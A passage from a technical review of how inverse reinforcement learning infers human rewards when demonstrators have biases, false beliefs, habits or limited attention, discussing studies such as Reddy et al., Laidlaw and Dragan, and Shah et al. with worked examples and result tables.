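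Some errors of this kind do little harm. Suppose the cyclist knows routes of 10, 12 and 20 minutes and takes the fastest. A researcher initially thinks it equally likely that each minute lowers or raises her reward by 0.2, and assumes $\beta=1$. With all three routes included, the researcher infers an 85% probability that she dislikes long rides. Without the 20-minute route, the probability falls to 60%, which still favours the correct conclusion.

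Now suppose she knows only two routes, of 20 and 25 minutes, and takes the faster one. If the researcher assumes the correct options, the probability that she dislikes long rides is 73%. But if the researcher assumes that she chose between routes of 10, 12 and 20 minutes, she seems to have picked the slowest, and the probability that she *enjoys* long rides is 91%. Adding the 25-minute route to the assumed options lowers this to 77%, because she rejected that slower route.

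Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, using four grids with a goal and varying amounts of lava. The simulated person picked the best path from a random set, and the robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different set. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the correct options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

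| Did the person have the best path? | Paths the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's paths | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's paths and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's paths and some extra ones | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's paths and some extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's paths and some extra ones | 2.06 |

The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other without changing the person's choice. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and both versions of the error are equally likely. In practice, the two versions may not be equally likely, because a robot with a complete map will usually assume the person has too many options.

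The last row includes cases where the robot inferred the opposite of the person's preferences. In one, the person chose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the paths the robot considered, this was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long trips. Such errors were rare. The median regret was zero in every row, and one trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the total in the last row.

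Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because the person's choice is then less likely to look like the worst one available. Even one extra option can still be harmful, though. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and regret was 0.67.

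### Teaching or simply acting

People who know someone is learning from them may act differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues the reward, from a pedagogic person, who acts to teach it. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both use the pavement. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to 33%, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. The literal robot is less sure than it should be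 if the person was teaching, and the pedagogic robot is certain without good reason if the person was just walking to work.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is at least as bad in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$:

$$U(\text{teacher, pedagogic robot}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, pedagogic robot}).$$

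The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds if teaching helps a literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does.

The next analysis used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people were paid only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned the points that the learner scored. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

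A pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot with teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, although this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers.

One reason is that people differed in how much they taught. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated the other 30% as literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal robot. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

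A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but giving the pedagogic robot this mixture didn't improve its inferences. Mixing in even 1% of the second model greatly improved predictions, probably because this removes the very low probabilities that dominate a likelihood score.

Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring goals. In their example, three people have goal A, and two of them turn left while one goes straight. Six have goal B, and two of them go straight while four turn right. One model matches these shares exactly, while another swaps the shares going straight and turning right for goal B. Given the people's goals, the observed actions are four times as probable under the exact model as under the other. But a robot that starts with equal probabilities for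 the two goals assigns the nine people's true goals a joint probability of 12.5% with the exact model and 14.8% with the other.

This reversal depends on the prior being wrong, as goal B is actually twice as common. With the correct prior, the exact model scores 14.8% and the other model scores 12.8%. When both models are imperfect, a reversal can occur even with the correct prior, since one model may mispredict details unrelated to the goal.

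### Which errors matter, and for whom

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Chan and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. Hong's group estimated one number within a fixed range, so its squared error was bounded. Chan and colleagues chose between dozens of rewards using short records, and their log loss had no upper limit when a posterior was confident and wrong.

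The severity also depends on the type of error. A wrong noise level does little harm when the reward weights can rescale to compensate. Many of the severe errors come from assuming that the person considered and rejected an option they did not take. In fact, the traveller never looked as far as the upper cell, and the cyclist had never heard of the faster routes. Adding noise to the model weakens such evidence, but it still supports the wrong reward weights.

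Simulations are good evidence that these failures can happen, but weaker evidence of how often they happen with real people. In Milli and Dragan's simulation, the pedagogic robot was the better one for teachers, but data from real teachers did not support this result. Simulated people usually have one bias of constant strength, whereas Kim and colleagues cite evidence that real people plan less far ahead under time pressure and may stop considering a course of action once it involves a large loss. The two tests with human data also used games in which the researchers set the goal, so they don't show how large the errors are when people pursue their own goals.

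A bias measured in people may be an artifact of the model used to measure it. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a standard learning model to simulated agents that drew correct Bayesian conclusions from random feedback. The fitted model showed the same biases reported in humans, including a tendency to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. A researcher who measured this bias in people and then built it into a simulation could be reproducing an error in the learning model.

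## Demonstrator models that include bias and limited attention

A single rationality coefficient can't describe an error that always goes in the same direction, such as the cyclist's underestimate of how often the lift bridge is up. To model that error, a researcher has to add parameters for her beliefs. Other models add parameters for habit, effort, eyesight or attention, and Kim and colleagues' model similarly lets foresight vary with the situation. Each addition can make the model more realistic, but researchers may then attribute behaviour to the new parameters when it really came from the person's preferences.

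### False beliefs about how the controls work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people choose sensibly given what they think their actions do. Their model keeps the soft Bellman equation but replaces the real transitions with the ones the person believes in, $T_\phi$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The added parameters, $\phi$, describe those beliefs. The researchers fit $\phi$ by giving people tasks with known rewards and maximising the likelihood of the actions people took, with a penalty for values that violate the equation. They can't fit $\phi$ to what happened after each action, because people expected something else to happen.

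Observing a person on one task is not enough to infer what they believe the buttons do. If they are steering towards a single target, a belief that every button leads straight there would explain anything they press. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the movements towards all of them. A further restriction is to assume that the person expects each button to do what some button really does. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, this assumption helped when a user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but not reliably when the mix-up differed from place to place.

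In the simulations, maximum causal entropy IRL learned the wrong rewards from users with false beliefs when it assumed they knew the real transitions, but learned accurate rewards when it used their fitted beliefs. Estimating the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first.

In the human test, 12 people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The fitted beliefs described a game slower than the real one and explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. The researchers then built an assistant that used these beliefs to infer where the player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

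The assistant's success is only indirect evidence about the players' beliefs. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help players with slow reactions even if they understood the physics perfectly. Reddy and colleagues similarly mention that people may know the physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. They didn't infer rewards from the human players, so the evidence that fitted beliefs improve reward inference comes only from simulations.

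### Mistakes that persist

When the reward is known, the Boltzmann-rational model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter with three routes worth 5, 4 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the model gives the best route a probability of 72%. If the commuter takes the second-best route four days in a row, the model still gives the best route 72% on the fifth day. Their alternative gives the second-best route 73%, because it allows for people who keep making the same choice.

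Their model applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto \mu_\alpha(\pi)\,\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$. The added parameter, $\alpha$, sets how consistent people tend to be before the reward comes into it. A low $\alpha$ favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, and Laidlaw and Dragan chose 0.2. As a person acts, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards policies that match what they have done so far.

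There are too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them. It takes the state and a set of random numbers as input, and each set produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another, and it requires no human data. A second network, trained on behaviour simulated from these policies, then predicts a person's next action from their earlier ones.

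Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as behaviour cloning trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person.

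They assumed that the reward was known and left reward inference to later work. Persistence could matter a great deal for that inference. Suppose the cyclist has two routes and takes the same one on ten mornings, and a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that this route is one minute better or one minute worse for her. With $\beta=1$, the odds that the route is better are about 22,000 to 1 if she chose afresh each morning, but only 2.7 to 1 if she chose once by the same formula and then kept to the route out of habit.

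Skalse and Abate's result implies that softmax over $Q^*$ can recover the right optimal policy as long as the best action is the most likely one. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far in claiming that the correct reward can't be inferred from behaviour if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. When a bad habit makes a worse action the most likely one, Skalse and Abate's condition fails, and a model of persistence could help.

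### Noise and effort in movement

When someone reaches for a cup, their hand may miss because they misjudged where the cup was, because their muscles are imprecise, or because aiming more carefully wasn't worth the effort. A single $\beta$ combines all three. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, give each its own parameter. Their simulated person minimises

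$$\lVert e_T-e^*\rVert^2 + c_v\lVert \dot e_T\rVert^2 + c_a\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the squared distance from the target at the end, the second penalises a hand that is still moving, and the third penalises effort. Two more parameters set the noise in the person's muscles and in their perception.

The person acts on a belief about where things are, but the researcher can't observe that belief. The method therefore keeps a probability distribution over what the person might believe at each moment and updates it from the recorded movement. To keep the calculation manageable, it approximates the movement as linear around the recorded path and the uncertainty as Gaussian. The researcher then looks for the costs and noise levels that make the recorded path most likely.

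In simulated reaching, the median error in the estimated parameters was 11%, compared with 93% for a method based on maximum causal entropy. In a navigation task the figures were 31% and 199%.

Another simulation shows that ignoring the limits of a person's perception can lead a method to infer a preference they don't have. A simulated person had to reach a target in a room where they could judge their position well only near a light. They went to the light first, to find out where they were, and then to the target. The maximum causal entropy method inferred that they liked being near the light, while the new method correctly attributed the detour to poor eyesight in the dark. Similarly, if the cyclist rides to a corner to see whether the bridge is up, a researcher who assumes that she already knows will infer that she likes the corner.

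All of these tests used simulated behaviour, but Straub and Rothkopf (2022) tested an earlier model of the same kind on human data in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. They reanalysed data from three people who followed a blurred, randomly moving blob with a computer mouse. The model's parameters covered perceptual noise, muscle noise, the penalty on effort and the person's beliefs about how the blob moved. It fitted the tracking data far better than a model of perception alone, even after a correction for its extra parameters. Two of the three people seemed to believe, wrongly, that the blob's velocity carried over from moment to moment.

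The same people had also done a separate task in which they only had to judge the blobs' positions, which gave an independent measure of their perceptual noise. For all but the faintest blobs, the estimate from tracking was 2.39 times the independent measure on average, compared with 3.46 times for the model of perception alone. The original article gave these ratios as 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf's *Correction* (2024) explains that their code had multiplied by $\sqrt2$ where it should have divided.

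The richer model therefore moved the estimate in the right direction, but the estimate was still more than twice the correct value. Neither the fit to the tracking data nor parameter recovery, which worked well on simulated data, could have revealed this error.

### Objects a driver ignores

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans well but leaves things out. The driver first selects a set of objects, $C$, to pay attention to, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of selecting a set is

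$$P(C|s) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big).$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan actually works, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set, each of which takes effort to keep in mind. Each $\phi_i$ counts the objects of one type in the set, such as patches of ice. The added parameters $\lambda_i$ describe the driver's biases, and a negative value means the driver tends to ignore that type. The researcher can't observe which objects the driver had in mind, so the likelihood of a trip averages over all possible sets.

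Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a small grid and estimated each driver's biases from 125 trips. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but had more trouble with the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a 100-point penalty and ended the trip, so drivers had a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias was. This bias was therefore harder to estimate because it rarely changed what drivers did.

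The researchers then ran standard IRL on the behaviour of a driver who tended to ignore ice. They let it fit rewards for driving on ice, along with $\beta$, the discount factor and a rate of purely random actions. The fitted policy was still much noisier than the driver and drove over different patches of ice. Rewards for driving on ice therefore can't always reproduce the behaviour of a driver who fails to notice it. But the researchers picked the scenario to demonstrate this failure, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is.

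A larger test used ten scenes from recordings of real traffic. A program drove one car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and the researchers recovered the program's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. The method has not been tested on human drivers, and in both tests the researchers knew the reward. The model also assumes that a driver decides what to notice once, at the start, although real drivers respond when a child steps into the road.

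### A rationality coefficient for each feature

Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate coefficient for each feature:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole movement. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about $w_i$. The robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

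The ambiguity also arises in less extreme cases. When each feature has its own coefficient, $\beta$ no longer cancels out of the exchange rate between minutes and crossings. If the cyclist gives crossings half as much attention as time, a crossing that seemed as bad to her as two extra minutes may really be as bad as four. Giving different people separate coefficients, as in Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, does not by itself cause this problem, because each person's $\beta$ still applies equally to all features.

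Merker and colleagues therefore set the coefficients according to which features the teacher probably neglected, instead of fitting them freely. They observe that a feature someone is controlling varies little between demonstrations, so the robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which people did or didn't control it, and picks the features that the teacher most probably neglected. It then names them, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When fitting the reward, the method gives the named features a low coefficient in the first demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

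In the human test, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: with no guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the neglected feature. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward, the new demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They worsened it by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour.

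Most of this benefit came from the coefficients. When the researchers gave all features equal coefficients, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the result worse, by 0.017. When they used the special coefficients in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature helped mainly because it justified assuming what the person was attending to.

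The study leaves two parts of the method untested on people. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect neglect. The researchers also told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so nobody had reason to be indifferent to the laptop.

### Learning the bias from data

All of these models require the researcher to choose which kind of error to allow for. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planning process instead. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and returned a policy, using repeated calculations that resemble the Bellman equation. They could train the network to match someone's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

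One study tested two methods of inferring rewards from the behaviour of simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. The first method trained a planner, a model of how people act given their rewards, on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The second method had no known rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to match 8,000 policies.

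The simulated people included an optimal planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing it. The first method averaged 89.5% of the maximum and the second 86.4%. The same type of network scored 79.7% when trained to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when trained to assume optimality.

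Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1%, about 11 points more than the learned ones. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison does. Across the six demonstrator types without added noise, the exact planner averaged 96% and the first learning method 87%. Across the six noisy types, the exact planner averaged only 48% and the first learning method 92%. The exact planner was probably set for too little noise, in which case fitting $\beta$ might have closed much of the gap without learning a planner.

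Both methods assumed that a person plans in the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The first method also needed known rewards, and the second needed people to be close to optimal. Without initial training on optimal behaviour, the second method's performance collapsed. The next table gives the results for an optimal demonstrator.

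| Planner | True reward earned | Actions predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Started near optimal, then fitted together with the rewards | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Fitted together with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The planner fitted from scratch predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing about the reward. The new grids had the same rewards but different walls, so the predictions were tested on unfamiliar maps. The network could encode the reward in any way, even giving a high number to a square to avoid, as long as the planner treated the code consistently. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The exact planner predicted actions poorly but recovered much more about the reward. Its accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good,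 while earning a high reward mainly requires finding the most valuable square.

### What a flexible model can absorb

The argument for richer models is that a wrong model of the demonstrator causes errors in the inferred reward, as when the simulated person seemed to like the light. The results above support this, but they also show that a flexible model's parameters can absorb effects that belong to the reward. A better fit doesn't show which of these has happened.

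The bridge example illustrates this with only a few parameters. Suppose $\beta=1$, and the cyclist's trip takes 11 minutes by the reliable street, or 10 minutes by the bridge plus a delay if the bridge is up. When the delay is 10 minutes, she takes the bridge half the time. The table compares three explanations for this behaviour and their predictions if the delay changes.

| Explanation | 5-minute delay | 10-minute delay | 20-minute delay |
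|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the bridge is up on 20% of mornings and enjoys the river as much as saving a minute | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| She cares only about time and thinks the bridge is up on 10% of mornings | 62% | 50% | 27% |
| She knows it is up on 20% of mornings, but minds a minute of waiting half as much as a minute of riding | 62% | 50% | 27% |

Changing the delay can separate the first explanation from the other two. With a 20-minute delay, about 60 mornings would usually be enough. But changing the delay cannot separate the second from the third, because her choices depend only on the believed chance of a delay multiplied by how much she minds waiting. A researcher can estimate how much she minds waiting by assuming that the demonstrator knows the true chance, but fitting both quantities gives only their product, as with $\beta$ and the reward weights.

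Adding a parameter is therefore worthwhile for inferring rewards when evidence other than the choices used to infer them can determine its value. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the only aim is to predict trips like those recorded.

### Evidence that can separate bias from preference

Tasks with known rewards are the most direct source of evidence, and Reddy and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both relied on them. If the researcher pays the cyclist only for arriving quickly, her enjoyment of the river and her relaxed attitude to waiting should matter much less, so her choices reveal more about her beliefs. This method has the same limitations as a calibration task, and it also works only if her beliefs and habits carry over to her ordinary trips.

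Varied environments help when they change the bias and the preference differently, as the longer delay does for the river. Information can help in the same way. If someone shows the cyclist an accurate record of bridge openings and she believes it, the second explanation predicts that her bridge use will fall from 50% to 27%, while the third predicts no change.

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at something before choosing. If the robot's teacher never glanced at the laptop, they are more likely to have overlooked it than to be indifferent to it. Gaze can also reveal beliefs. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which people watched two places for an event, and their eye movements followed their changing beliefs rather than the features of the image. But gaze also depends partly on the reward. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, people attend to whatever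 affects their plans, so a teacher who doesn't care about the laptop has little reason to look at it.

Questionnaires are an easy way to ask people about their beliefs directly. In the Lunar Lander study, unassisted players gave an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 for understanding how to complete the task, but only 4.6 for intuitively understanding the physics. This supports the idea that their difficulty came from mistaken beliefs about the physics rather than an unclear goal. Self-reports work less well for things people can't observe in themselves, such as noise in their muscles.

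A separate task can measure some of a demonstrator's limits, such as reaction speed. In *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression*, subjects pushed a joystick as quickly as possible when a car moved, and in another task they drove a car quickly to a stop sign. The first task measures how fast a person can react, so the researcher doesn't have to attribute all slow driving to a lack of motivation. Such a measurement can also expose a faulty model. If Straub and Rothkopf had fixed perceptual noise at the value from the position-judging task, the other parameters would have had to account for the unexplained variation, and the estimated cost of effort might have changed for reasons unrelated to effort.
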